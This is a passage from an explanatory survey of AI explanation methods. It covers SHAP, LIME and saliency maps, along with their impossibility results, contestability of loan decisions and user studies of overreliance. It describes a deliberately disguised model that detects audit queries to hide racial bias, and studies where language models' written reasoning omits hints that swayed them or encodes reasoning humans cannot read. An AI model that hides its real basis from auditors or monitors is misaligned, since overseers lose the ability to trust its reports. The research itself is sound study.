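But the explanation describes *g*, which may approximate *f* poorly. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no linear model that fits if the classifier is highly non-linear even close to the input, and they suggest measuring the fit and reporting it to the user. The choice of components also limits what an explanation can contain. If a model classifies a photograph as "retro" because of its sepia tone, no list of patches can convey that. The explanation can also vary by chance, because the copies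 of the input are random. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) treats this sampling as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook, while Ribeiro and colleagues consider the method fairly robust to it.

### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its members. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, used them to divide a model's output among its features, under the name SHAP. If a model has *M* features, the contribution of feature *i* is

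*φ*ᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*M* − |*S*| − 1)! / *M*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

The sum runs over every set *S* of features other than *i*, |*S*| is the number of features in *S*, and *v*(*S*) is the model's expected output when only the features in *S* are known. The result is the change in expected output when feature *i* is revealed, averaged over all possible orders of revealing the features one at a time.

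Lundberg and Lee prove that Shapley values are the only additive attribution with three properties. First, the contributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its baseline, the output expected when no features are known. Second, a feature missing from the input gets zero. Third, if the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before to every combination of other features, its contribution does not fall. They also show that LIME's linear fit returns Shapley values when it uses particular weights instead of its rule-of-thumb ones.

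The proof makes SHAP look more objective than it is. As *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out, the result is unique only after somebody has chosen *v*, and that choice affects the contributions. The lender's score is income minus debt, so the applicant with a recorded income of 45 and debt of 30 scores 15. For a linear model with independent features, a feature's contribution is its weight times its difference from the average. If the average applicant has an income of 50 and a debt of 20, income contributes −5 to her score and debt −10. If the lender instead compares her with applicants who average 40 and 10, income contributes +5 and debt −20. In both cases the baseline score is 30 and the contributions add up to −15. Both sets of contributions are correct Shapley values, but her income lowers her score in one explanation and raises it in the other.

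### One attribution for two models

Even with a fixed baseline, different models can receive the same attribution. For example, one might output *a* × *b* and the other (*a* + *b*)/2.

| Input (*a*, *b*) | *a* × *b* | (*a* + *b*)/2 |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0.5 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |

For the output at (1, 1) against the baseline (0, 0), a feature's Shapley value is its average contribution over the two orders in which the features can change from 0 to 1. In the product model, *a* adds 0 if it changes first, because *b* is still 0, and adds 1 if it changes second. Its Shapley value is (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5, and by symmetry *b* has the same value. In the averaging model, each feature adds 0.5 in either order. Both models therefore get the attribution (0.5, 0.5), although at (1, 0) the product model outputs 0 and the averaging model outputs 0.5.

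If *a* stands for a steady income and *b* for a clean credit record, an applicant who has both would learn that each contributed half of her score. She could not tell whether losing one would halve her score or reduce it to zero. The attribution is accurate as an average over the orders in which features are added, but it doesn't determine what the model would do with a different applicant.

If the four inputs count equally and the linear model may include a constant, LIME's fit to them also gives both features a weight of 0.5 in both models. The fit is exact for the averaging model but off by 0.25 at every input for the product. Ribeiro and colleagues proposed reporting the fit to provide this kind of warning.

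A fuller explanation can separate the models by giving the pair of features its own number. The product model then gets 1 for the pair and 0 for each feature alone, while the averaging model gets 0.5 for each feature and 0 for the pair. A post by Jessica on a statistics blog hosted at Columbia University describes a talk in which the theorist Ulrike Luxburg discussed this extension. The extended explanation recovers the model exactly if it includes interactions among as many features as the model's largest interaction involves. But a model with 20 features has 2²⁰ − 1 possible terms, which is more than a million and too many for anyone to read. Luxburg concluded that the guarantees are of little use for the complex models that need explaining, and that the simple models for which they hold hardly need it.

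### Saliency maps

A *saliency map* is a feature attribution for an image, usually a picture in which the important pixels are bright. The simplest version uses the gradient, which measures how much a very slight change to each pixel would change the output. The gradient distinguishes the two models at (1, 1), where it is 1 for each feature of the product and 0.5 for each feature of the average. But it cannot distinguish the product from *a* + *b* − 1, which has the same gradient and output there but outputs −1 at (0, 0), where the product outputs 0.

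*Integrated Gradients* averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline image, often a black one, to the actual image, and multiplies the average by the difference between the two images. For the product model, this again gives 0.5 to each feature. *Guided backpropagation* discards negative values as it computes the gradient backwards through the network, which produces cleaner-looking pictures.

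In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on the model at all. In one test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and compared the maps before and after. In the other, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, though it did no better than chance on new images. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. A map that stays the same in either test cannot explain what the model has learned.

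Plain gradients passed, as did GradCAM, which uses the gradient at a late layer of the network. Guided backpropagation and its combination with GradCAM failed. In the weight test, their maps did not change however much of the network the researchers randomised. Maps from Integrated Gradients still showed the outline of a bird after several stages of randomisation, even though the positive and negative values no longer matched the originals. Adebayo and colleagues attribute this to multiplying by the input, which carries the picture's shapes into the map. They also found that some saliency maps closely resemble the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines without using a model.

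Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images may have caused some of the failures. If a picture contains only a handwritten digit, a trained network should respond mainly to the digit, and an untrained one may too, so correct maps of the two could look alike. They designed tasks for which the correct maps would differ. In one, each picture combined two photographs, for example an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed this test because it highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both photographs for an untrained one.

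Yona and Greenfeld accept the principle that a map should depend on the model, but they suspect that the randomisation test is too weak to choose between methods. Passing it is not enough to show that a map is true of the model, because a program that coloured pixels at random, using the model's weights to seed its random numbers, would also pass. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the test to a newer image model and infers from the changed maps that the highlighted regions are the ones the model uses. The test supports only the weaker claim that the maps depend on the model's weights.

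### A biased model with innocent explanations

The failures so far were accidental, but *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that somebody can also hide a model's bias deliberately. LIME and SHAP query a model with artificial inputs, made by adding noise to a real record or replacing some of its values. Many of these inputs look unlike any real person's record, so a program can learn to recognise them.

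The researchers built a model from a detector and two rules. The detector classified each input as real or artificial. The model applied a rule based only on race or sex to real inputs and a harmless rule that used another feature to artificial ones. An auditor who ran LIME or SHAP would therefore mostly be examining the harmless rule.

They tried this on records of 6,172 criminal defendants from Florida, 1,994 US communities and 1,000 German loan applicants. In the attack on LIME, the harmless feature replaced the sensitive one as the most important in every test record for the defendants and the communities, and in 91% of the records for the loan applicants. The model still gave the same output as the openly biased rule on every test record. The attack worked less well on SHAP. The sensitive feature was no longer ranked first in 84% of the records for defendants, 100% for communities and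 85% for loan applicants, and the disguised model gave the same output as the biased rule on 91%, 75% and 80% of the records respectively.

LIME and SHAP both identified the sensitive feature correctly before the model was disguised, and they still did so afterwards when the detector was poor, so the experiment does not show that they usually miss bias. A simple table of the disguised model's outputs by race, using real records, would have shown the bias. Researchers have also worked on defences against the attack, as in *SHLIME* (2025).

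A lender may be able to give a misleading account without any disguise. In the talk that Jessica describes, Luxburg distinguished cases where both sides want an accurate explanation from cases where the provider has other interests, as when a company has refused a loan. Different methods explain the same prediction differently, and a single method's explanation can change a lot after a slight change to the model. The company can therefore choose an explanation that suits it and is faithful by some definition, just as the lender could choose between the two baselines for the applicant's income.

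### An impossibility theorem

Two different models can receive the same attribution, as the product and the average did. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that some widely used methods give the same attribution to models that a user needs to tell apart.

The theorem covers methods that are *complete* and *linear*. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the model's output minus the model's average output on the baseline. It is linear if, for any model that is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

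The user wants to know how the model behaves when one feature moves within a small range around its current value, for instance whether raising the feature raises the output. The theorem assumes that the baseline lies at least partly outside this range. It also assumes that the possible models include some that combine this behaviour inside the range with simple, piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet this second condition.

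Suppose the user has to decide between two hypotheses about the model from the attribution alone. *Specificity* is the chance of keeping the first hypothesis when it is true, and *sensitivity* is the chance of rejecting it when the second is true, each for the least favourable model. Under these conditions,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss already reaches this limit, with a specificity and a sensitivity of 0.5 each, so the user has no guarantee of doing better than guessing.

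A model with one feature shows why. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 1. Completeness then fixes the attribution at *f*(1) − *f*(0). Suppose one model outputs *x*/2 everywhere, and another outputs 2*x* up to *x* = 0.5 and 1.5 − *x* after that. Both output 0 at the baseline and 0.5 at the input, so the feature's attribution is 0.5 in both, but raising the feature slightly above 1 increases the first model's output and decreases the second's. Bilodeau and colleagues prove more generally that, for any behaviour near the input and any attribution, some model has both. A positive attribution therefore does not imply that raising the feature raises the output, nor does a zero attribution imply that the feature is irrelevant. Bilodeau and colleagues mention a study of cancer trials in which the researchers took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an entry criterion had no effect on the trial's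 result.

Attribution methods can still work in some cases despite the theorem. Most of them describe a linear model correctly. The theorem doesn't apply to the plain gradient, which is not complete, and the gradient reliably answers questions about sufficiently small changes. The theorem also shows failure only in the worst case, and ordinary training might produce models that are easier to explain. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this possibility by training ten networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They found the right answers by varying one feature at a time and observing the output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did much better than chance on the images.

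The theorem also does not prevent people from testing the model directly. A user can find out whether a watermark affects the output by changing the watermark many times and running the model each time. In an example with ten pixels and a limit on how fast the output can change, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect a relevant effect more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The required number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features. The approach is the same as cutting out the copyright tag, and it requires the user to know which feature to test.

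Another approach is to attribute a model's output to groups of features instead of single ones. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a separate impossibility result, in which single-feature attributions fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features. It then proves a positive result for group attributions.

### What language models write about themselves

When a user asks why a language model gave an answer, the model can reply in ordinary sentences. Sarkar (2024) argues in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* that these replies are not explanations in the usual sense, because the model generates them the same way it generated the answer, without access to the internal computations that produced the answer. He adds that the same is true when a user asks for the answer and the explanation together, although each may then influence the other.

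Sarkar argues from how the models work, not from an experiment, and the argument is most convincing for explanations written after the answer. A chain of thought comes before the answer, and the model uses it as input when generating the answer, so it can influence the result. It may still leave out something that affected the answer. Researchers test for such omissions by planting a hint in the prompt and checking whether the chain of thought mentions the hint when it changes the answer.

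*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes the earlier experiments. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues added biasing cues to difficult reasoning questions, such as a supposed expert's preferred answer. The cues systematically changed the models' answers, but the written reasoning did not mention them. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tried six kinds of hint on two models trained to reason at length. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. In a related experiment, models that had learned during training to exploit such hints for reward mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

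Young repeated the hint test on 12 openly available models, using 498 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six hints, all of which pointed to the same wrong answer. A hint counted as influential if the model switched to that answer. The faithfulness rate is then

(influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint) / (all influenced answers)

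Measuring the faithfulness rate does not require knowing the right answer. Young notes that about 6.7% of the official answers in one of his two question sets are wrong, which distorts the models' measured accuracy but not their measured faithfulness.

He had another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint. Separately, he used a program that accepted any reasoning containing certain key phrases and passed the rest to a panel of three other models. The table covers the five text hints; the sixth only reordered the options.

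| Hint | Influenced answers | Acknowledged, by Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, by key phrases and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor favours this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Hidden data tags give this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
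| Someone obtained this answer without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All | 10,276 | 69.7% | 82.6% |

As judged by Claude Sonnet 4, the models ranged from 39.7% (ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale), and model size explained little of the difference. These rates are higher than those Chen and colleagues found, but they do not show that models have become more honest. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here and 39% in the earlier study, a gap Young attributes to more explicit hints, a more lenient standard and possible updates to the model.

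The result for the professor hint depends heavily on the standard used. Nearly all the reasoning mentioned the professor, but the judge found in only about half of the cases that the answer depended on the professor's view. In many of the others, the model may have mentioned the opinion and then presented the answer as its own conclusion. No human graders checked either method. The low rate for the earlier-conversation hint may be partly an artefact, because that hint changed only about 11% of answers, and some of those might have changed anyway.

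Users often see less of a model's output than the researchers did. In a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets this as suppression, though a short final answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway.

Hint experiments are also a hard test for a chain of thought, because a model can copy a suggested answer without any written reasoning. But a model may be unable to multiply two eight-digit numbers without writing down the intermediate products. If it writes them down and gets the right result, they probably contributed to it. On this view, written reasoning is most informative when the model cannot do the task without it. Young cites a similar position from Baker and colleagues, who argue that a chain of thought can be very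 useful for monitoring a model even if it is not strictly faithful.

Researchers can test whether a model needs its written reasoning by changing it. Lanham and colleagues cut Claude models' reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it, then checked whether the answers changed. According to Young, the effect varied substantially from task to task. Even when a model needs the text to reach its answer, the text may not mean what it appears to mean. Roger and Greenblatt showed that language models can encode reasoning in text in a way human readers cannot interpret.

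A stricter solution is to have ordinary software, rather than the language model, produce the final answer. In a method by Lyu and colleagues, which Young also describes, the model translates a question into a program, and the software runs it. Anyone can then trace how the program produced the answer, but not why the model wrote that program. The method works only for questions that can be put into code.

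## Why a true explanation does not show that the output is correct

Even an explanation that reports exactly what the model computed doesn't show that the output is correct. Someone who knew only the model and the input could write the whole explanation, but the output is correct only if it matches facts outside both.

Two applicants to the lender in the loan example could have identical files, each listing an income of 45 and a debt of 30, even though one owes 30 and the other owes 3. Both would be refused with the same true explanation, that a score of 15 is too low. Only the second refusal would rest on a false record, which a bank statement would reveal but the explanation would not.

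In *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) distinguish the true rule that links cases to labels, the model's rule, and the model's errors, which are the cases where the two rules differ. Explanation methods mostly work from the model's rule. Explanations can therefore improve people's understanding of that rule, but they can't improve people's understanding of the true rule or the model's errors without assumptions about what people already know about the task. This qualification matters because people usually do know something about the task. A doctor who looks at a scan knows where the prostate is, and most borrowers expect a higher income to help them get a loan.

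### Three standards for a decision

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, by Freiesleben, Meding and König, examines how much such knowledge helps people when they combine it with an explanation. Suppose a lender wants to know whether an applicant will repay, which nobody can observe in advance. Let *y* be 1 if she repays and 0 if she doesn't. Let *x* be her true features, such as income and debt, and *x̃* the features in her file. The true probability that someone with features *x* repays is *p*(*x*), the model's estimate is *p̂*, and the lender approves anyone whose estimate exceeds a threshold *τ*.

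| Decision | Approve if | For the applicant who owes 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Normatively correct | *y* = 1 | Nobody knows yet |
| Epistemically correct | *p*(*x*) > *τ* | Approve, if enough people with a true score of 42 repay |
| Actual | *p̂*(*x̃*) > *τ* | Refuse, because her recorded score is 15 |

The actual decision can differ from the epistemically correct one because the model estimates badly or because the file is wrong. The epistemically correct decision can differ from the normatively correct one because of bad luck, for instance when a borrower with excellent prospects loses her job. "Normatively correct" means only that the decision achieves the lender's own aim of lending to people who repay, so a normatively correct decision could still be unfair or unlawful.

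### An error somewhere nearby

Freiesleben and colleagues pair three common intuitions with three explanation methods. People expect very similar applicants to get the same decision, but a counterfactual explanation may show that a tiny change would have reversed it. They expect some features to affect the decision in only one direction, but LIME may give such a feature a weight with the wrong sign. They also regard certain facts as sufficient reason for a decision, which can conflict with an *anchor*, a set of conditions under which the model almost always gives the same decision for cases near the one being explained.

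The paper proves that such a conflict, even if the intuition is sound, shows only that the model makes an error somewhere near the person's case. The proof is short for counterfactuals. If two people should get the same decision and the model gives them different ones, it is wrong about exactly one of them, but the explanation doesn't show which.

The paper's counterexamples use a single feature *x* between 0 and 1. In terms of loans, suppose a person's true chance of repaying equals *x* and the approval threshold is 0.5, so the lender should approve people with *x* above 0.5. The model estimates this chance as 2*x* for people with *x* below 0.5 and 2 − 2*x* for everyone else, so it approves people with *x* between 0.25 and 0.75.

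An applicant at 0.2 gets an estimate of 0.4 and is refused. Her counterfactual explanation is that the lender would have approved her at 0.26. She objects, rightly, that such a small difference shouldn't matter. But her refusal is correct, and the lender's error is that it would approve her at 0.26, where the true chance of repaying is only 26%.

At *x* = 0.6, LIME shows that the model's estimate falls as *x* rises, although the true chance of repaying rises. LIME's straight line fits the model perfectly near this point, so the explanation is completely faithful. Its conflict with the true trend does reveal bad estimates, such as 0.9 for someone with *x* = 0.55. But the model still correctly approves everyone with *x* between 0.5 and 0.7.

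The result for anchors needs a qualification. In the paper's counterexample the person is at 0.55, so the intuition that anyone below 0.5 should be refused does not apply to her. If a sound rule of this kind did cover her and the model decided otherwise, the decision would be wrong. But she could show this from the rule and the decision alone, without the anchor.

Freiesleben and colleagues also produced a conflict using real data on 1,000 German loan applicants. They trained a decision tree without limiting its size, and it refused an applicant who asked for 1,344 but would have approved the same applicant for 1,382. The refusal may have been right and the hypothetical approval wrong, even though the applicant seems to have a strong case for an appeal because borrowing more should not make someone a safer risk. The tree was deliberately poor, with an accuracy of 68% in a dataset where 70%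 of applicants were good risks.

### What justifies reversing a decision

Freiesleben and colleagues describe three kinds of evidence that they consider good enough, by the decision-maker's own standards, to overturn a decision. They argue that EU data protection law may already give people a right to this evidence.

Developers who repeat a training procedure with different random seeds or settings get many models of similar accuracy, and these can disagree about a particular person. Suppose 70 of 100 models refuse an applicant and 30 approve her. If refusal is correct, 30 models are wrong about her, and if approval is correct, 70 are. A model picked at random therefore has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about her, provided that her features are recorded accurately.

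This is the weakest of the three kinds of evidence. The 30% describes the lender's procedure for choosing a model, not the probability that this refusal is wrong. If refusal is correct, all 70 models that refuse her are right. The applicant can still show that the decision depended on an arbitrary choice, which may be a good reason for a person to review it. Agreement among the models would not show that a decision is right either, since 100 classifiers trained on the same X-rays may all rely on the same hospital marker.

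Wrong feature values are stronger evidence, and the applicant in the loan example has this kind. If the lender's rule is right for accurate inputs, and her accurate inputs lead to a different decision, the refusal was wrong. To show this, she needs proof that she owes 3 and the rule's result for 45 and 3. She can work out the result on paper if the rule is a subtraction, but if it is a model nobody can read, the lender would have to let her try other inputs. This argument assumes that the model is right when its inputs are, which a lender can hardly deny while relying on the model.

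The third kind is *overruling evidence*, relevant information that the model did not use. A student accused of cheating might produce handwritten notes and earlier drafts. A loan applicant who really does owe 30 might have savings of 50 that the lender's form doesn't ask about. The model may have been right about the features it had, but the lender usually has no model that includes the new information, so the applicant has to argue how much it should count.

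The paper supports the use of such evidence with a theorem that optimal decisions based on more features produce no more normatively incorrect decisions on average. If all errors count equally, this holds in general only when the threshold is 0.5. Suppose a lender approves only people whose chance of repaying exceeds 90%, and a group of applicants each has a 91% chance. The lender approves them all and is wrong about 9%. New information then splits the group into halves with chances of 99% and 83%. The lender now refuses the second half, most of whom would have repaid, and is wrong about (1% + 83%)/2 = 42% of the group. The lender is still better off, because a 90% threshold makes sense only if one default costs as much as nine lost customers. On that scale, the average cost per applicant falls from 0.09 × 9 = 0.81 to (0.01 × 9 + 0.83)/2 = 0.46. The principle therefore holds if each error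 is weighted by its cost, but some applicants are worse off.

### Explanation and intuition

Many people value explanations as a way to assess whether a decision is justified, but these results call that use into question. According to Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, most research on explainable AI treats explanation this way. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, examine how this is supposed to work. An explanation describes what the model relies on, and people then judge whether that is a sensible basis for the decision. They write that "intuition is the typical bridge from explanation to normative assessment".

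They see considerable value in this approach. A model has only its training data, whereas people have common sense and experts have knowledge of their field. Doctors who saw that a model associated asthma with a lower risk of dying from pneumonia could tell at once that something was wrong. In another well-known case, LIME revealed that a classifier meant to distinguish wolves from huskies relied on snow in the background, a problem anyone could see without training. People need to know what a model relies on before they can debate whether it should.

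These examples are compatible with the theorems because they concern the model as a whole, not a single output. A developer only needs to know that the model has an error somewhere, because she can then repair or withdraw it. The doctors learned that it was unsafe to use the pneumonia model to decide who should go home, but not that its prediction of low risk was wrong for any particular patient. A young asthmatic with mild pneumonia, for example, might have been at low risk. An applicant who wants a refusal overturned has to show an error in her own case, which is much harder.

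Selbst and Barocas themselves doubt that intuition is enough. It works for relationships that are obviously sensible or obviously absurd, but machine learning is most valuable when it finds patterns nobody expected. They cite a finding that employees who had installed a browser other than their computer's default stayed longer in their jobs. People can easily invent a story to explain this, but it may be false. While writing their article, Selbst and Barocas disagreed about whether the wolves or the huskies were in the snow, and they concluded that the story would have been just as convincing the other way round. They recommend that developers also document how and why they built a model, so that others can judge their choices.

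They also discuss a prominent proposal to use counterfactual explanations to contest decisions. In its only example of a successful challenge, the data were inaccurate or missing. Similarly, the explanation in the loan case helped the applicant by showing that the lender had used a debt of 30, but she knew the figure was false only because she knew what she owed.

### When an explanation is evidence

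An explanation doesn't have to prove that an output is right in order to be evidence for it. Chajewska (2013), in *Defining Explanation in Probabilistic Systems*, suggests that an incorrect explanation should be an expert's best sign of a problem. For that to work, wrong outputs must come with convincing explanations less often than right ones do. By Bayes' rule,

P(right | convincing) = P(convincing | right) × P(right) / P(convincing)

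where P(convincing) counts the convincing explanations of right and wrong outputs together. Suppose a model is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, and 80% of its right outputs come with a convincing explanation, which makes 720. If 80% of the 100 wrong outputs do too, there are 80 more, and 720 of the 800 outputs with convincing explanations are right. That is 90%, exactly the confidence people should have had without any explanation. If only 40% of the wrong outputs have convincing explanations, the share is 720 out of 760, or about 95%.

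| Wrong outputs with a convincing explanation | Share right if the explanation is convincing | Share right if it is not |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 88.3% | 97.3% |
| 80% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| 40% | 94.7% | 75.0% |
| 0% | 100% | 64.3% |

In the first row, a convincing explanation is a sign that the output may be wrong, which could happen if a system's explanations are most fluent when its outputs are wrong. In the third row, an unconvincing explanation changes people's confidence more than a convincing one does, which fits Chajewska's suggestion that a faulty explanation should alert an expert to a problem.

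The formula does not include faithfulness. The lender's subtraction is completely faithful, but it is just as convincing when the recorded debt is wrong, so it is no evidence that the record is right. Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary heat maps were unfaithful, but they were excellent evidence because they looked nicer when the output was correct. To find the two percentages, someone has to collect cases where the truth is known and count how often people find the explanations convincing, separately for right and wrong outputs. Like an accuracy figure, these percentages may change with different cases.

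*Cycles of Thought* (2024) compared explanations that a language model wrote for correct and incorrect answers. It first scored each explanation by its likelihood, which measures how readily the model would produce that text. Explanations for correct answers scored slightly higher on average, but the two sets of scores overlapped so much that they were hard to tell apart. A score based on logical entailment did better because it picked out a distinct group of explanations for wrong answers. An explanation that merely reads well may therefore be poor evidence that the answer is correct. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020) recommends that explanations meant to help people decide when to trust a single prediction should reflect how uncertain that prediction is.

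In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) consider an ideal reasoner who knows a model's inputs, its prediction and how both relate to the truth. They prove that she gains nothing from an explanation computed from those inputs and that prediction, because it contains no further information about the case. An explanation may still help real people notice something in the inputs that they would have missed.

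In one study's example, a doctor must decide whether to order a biopsy. Ordering one scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, and doing nothing scores 0.5. Using hospital records and chest X-rays, the researchers estimated that an ideal reasoner who used the patient's data would score about 0.12 higher on average (roughly a quarter more) than one who knew only how common the disease is. A reasoner who saw only the explanation would gain much less. Explanations that presented a similar patient were more informative than those from LIME and SHAP, but most of the useful information was still in the patient's data.

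### Explanations that people can check

For some tasks, real systems can achieve the last row of the table, where no wrong output has a convincing explanation. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that explanations improve people's decisions only to the extent that they help people check the answer. Their main example is a system that reports whether a maze has a path from the entrance to the exit. If it answers only "yes", the user must trust it or solve the maze herself. If it also draws the path, she can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. Nobody can draw a valid path through a maze that has none, so if the path passes this check, the "yes" is correct.

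The path would be just as valid if the system had guessed it or used a method quite different from the one it describes. Fok and Weld therefore consider faithfulness largely irrelevant to a single decision, though still useful to people who want to debug a model or predict how it will behave elsewhere. Conversely, a list of all the weights in a large linear model is faithful but gives the user no practical way to check the answer.

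Checkable answers can make even a poor system useful. Fok and Weld imagine someone who classifies 80% of images correctly on her own. She is helped by a system that is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations let her recognise its correct answers. She accepts those and classifies the rest herself, so her expected accuracy is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%. If she could not check the system's answers, she would do best to ignore it.

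Checking the path drawn through a maze can confirm that a path exists, but it cannot rule one out. If the drawn path crosses a wall, another path may still exist. A valid path also does not prove that the exit it leads to is the nearest of three. Fok and Weld expect that users could judge which exit is nearest if the system drew the shortest path to each one, although users would still have to trust that no shorter path existed.

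Whether people can check an answer depends on the question as well as on the type of explanation. When a system answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the supporting sentence in a trusted encyclopedia, the user can confirm the answer by reading that sentence. Highlighting is much less useful when a system has to decide whether a film review is favourable. In Fok and Weld's example, the system wrongly labels a review as positive and highlights its enthusiastic opening, but the reviewer ends by calling the film terrible. The model may have relied on the highlighted words, and they are a credible reason for its answer, so a user who reads only those words will probably accept the mistake. Conversely, when the answer is right but the reason is visibly wrong, the user may reject the answer, and even if she doesn't, she has to work it out herself.

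Most decisions people want explained are harder to check than a maze. Fok and Weld's survey of experiments with users mostly covers tasks such as predicting who will reoffend, where the features don't determine the outcome and no explanation could show what it will be. Similarly, nothing a lender could show a loan applicant would prove that she will or won't repay. She can check only parts of the decision, such as the subtraction and, with a bank statement, the recorded debt.

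## Whether explanations help people catch errors

Fok and Weld argue that explanations improve decisions only when they help people check the answer. If so, most explanations should do little to help people catch a system's errors. Researchers test this by giving people advice from an AI system, some of it wrong, with and without explanations. They worry most about *overreliance*, which means accepting wrong advice. If a person follows 16 of 20 pieces of wrong advice, their overreliance is 80%. *Underreliance* means rejecting advice that is right.

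People's overall accuracy can hide a change in overreliance. Suppose a system that answers yes-or-no questions is right on 80 out of 100. Without explanations, people accept 75 of the right answers and 12 of the wrong ones, so they are right on 75 + 8 = 83 questions. With explanations, they accept 79 of the right answers and 16 of the wrong ones, so they are right on 79 + 4 = 83. Their accuracy is the same, but overreliance, the share of wrong answers they accept, has risen from 60% to 80%. With a more accurate system, the same changes in acceptance rates would have raised their accuracy, even though they caught a smaller share of the errors.

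### Agreement with right and wrong advice

Many early experiments found that explanations improved people's decisions. In the experiments reviewed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), the AI system alone did better than people with its help. In one, people identified fake hotel reviews with 51.1% accuracy on their own and 74.6% with an explained recommendation, but the system alone scored 87.0%. People in such an experiment can improve just by agreeing with the system more often.

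Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the system was about as accurate as people. Some of their 1,626 crowd workers judged whether each of 50 beer or book reviews was positive, and the rest answered 20 reasoning questions from a law-school admission test. The system was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the law-school questions. Some participants worked alone, some saw the system's recommendation and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation, with about 100 people in each group. For the reviews, the explanations were highlighted words, selected either by LIME or by one of the researchers. For the law-school questions, they were short arguments that a researcher prepared in the same style for right and wrong options. Participants learned after each question whether they had been right, and they earned more for accuracy.

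On the beer reviews, people were 82% accurate alone and 89% accurate when they saw the system's recommendation and confidence. When they also saw LIME's explanation of the recommended answer, accuracy was 88%, not a significant difference. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy in the other two tasks either. On the beer reviews and the law-school questions, explaining only the recommended answer made people more accurate when the system was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

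The book reviews were an exception. When the system was wrong about one, people who saw such an explanation did 5% better than those who saw only the system's confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the system's mistakes on these reviews were easy to spot, so participants may have learned to rely on it less.

They also tried highlighting the evidence for both answers when the system's confidence was low, but this didn't improve accuracy significantly. Explanations may have had little to add because people could already use the confidence figure to tell where to be careful. In each set of 50 reviews, the system was right on 96% of the more confident half and 72% of the less confident half, where it made seven of its eight mistakes.

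The participants' opinions differed from these results. On the beer reviews, 70% of those who saw the human-written explanations found the system's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence. A survey showing that users are satisfied is therefore weak evidence that explanations improve their decisions.

### Clinicians and a biased model

Crowd workers judging beer reviews have little at stake and no special expertise. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar experiment with hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. As The Hospitalist describes it, each clinician read nine case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether they had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The researchers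 randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see AI predictions with image explanations and 231 to see predictions without them. Some predictions came from a model the researchers had deliberately biased.

Jabbour and colleagues found that clinicians' accuracy rose by 4.4% over their accuracy without AI when they saw the standard model's predictions with explanations. This figure combines the effects of the predictions and the explanations, so it does not show that the explanations helped. The biased model's predictions lowered accuracy by 11.3%, and explanations did not mitigate the harm. This result is more troubling, because explanations are supposed to reveal that a model relies on something irrelevant, and these clinicians had the training to recognise it.

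*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 systematic review, describes an experiment that separates the effect of an AI's predictions from the effect of its explanations. Thirty-five neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans in three successive conditions. They scored 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with its predictions and 88.5% when they also saw saliency maps. The last gain was not statistically significant and equals one more scan read correctly for every five surgeons.

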